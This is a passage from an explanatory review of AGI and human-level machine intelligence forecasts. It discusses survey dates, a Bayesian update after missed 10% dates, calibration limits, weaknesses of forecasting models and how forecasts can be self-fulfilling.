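Forecasts that use definitions like ESPAI's also depend on the task AI is slowest to master. HLMI includes all physical work, and Levermore found that robotics and game playing had fallen behind researchers' expectations while text had moved ahead. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

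The HLMI dates themselves have hardly been tested. Two 10% dates have passed without HLMI: 2022, from Müller and Bostrom's poll, and 2025, from ESPAI's 2016 round. Some readers may take this as a failure, but people who gave those dates thought there was a 90% chance that nothing would happen by then. Suppose a reader in 2013 had equal trust in two forecasters, one who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022 and one who gave it 1%. After 2022 passed, the reader's trust in the first should have fallen from 50% only to

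0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

or 48%. If HLMI had arrived by 2022, it would have risen to 91%. An early arrival says a great deal about who was right, and a quiet year says almost nothing. The next of these dates is 2027, the 10% date that Grace and colleagues report from the 2023 survey.

Sarma and colleagues think the field's basic weakness is that nobody can build up a record of forecasting AGI, because it will happen once or never. People may be well calibrated (events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) on whether a model will pass a certain score next year, but badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. AI researchers know the subject but have no proven skill at forecasting, superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group. The tournament results favour the researchers on short-range questions about AI,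 but nobody knows whether they would also do better at forecasting twenty years ahead.

Sarma and colleagues also criticise the models that forecasters use. A single person or team usually builds each influential model, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce the results, look for errors in the code or change the assumptions. Some inputs, such as how much computing the brain does, are uncertain by several powers of ten. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test these models as thoroughly as climate or economic models are tested, and to compare the models' predictions with events as they happen.

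Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the evidence as "high" for trends in computing power and investment and for the general shift towards earlier AGI dates, but "low" for forecasts of a particular year. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts AGI. The high rating for the shift in dates still seems generous, because forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new models. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same mistakes.

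A last difficulty is that forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips but became a target that chipmakers planned their research around because they expected competitors to keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can speed up its development by attracting money and talented people to AI, or slow it down by frightening governments into restricting research. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which give separate dates for different levels of investment or policies.
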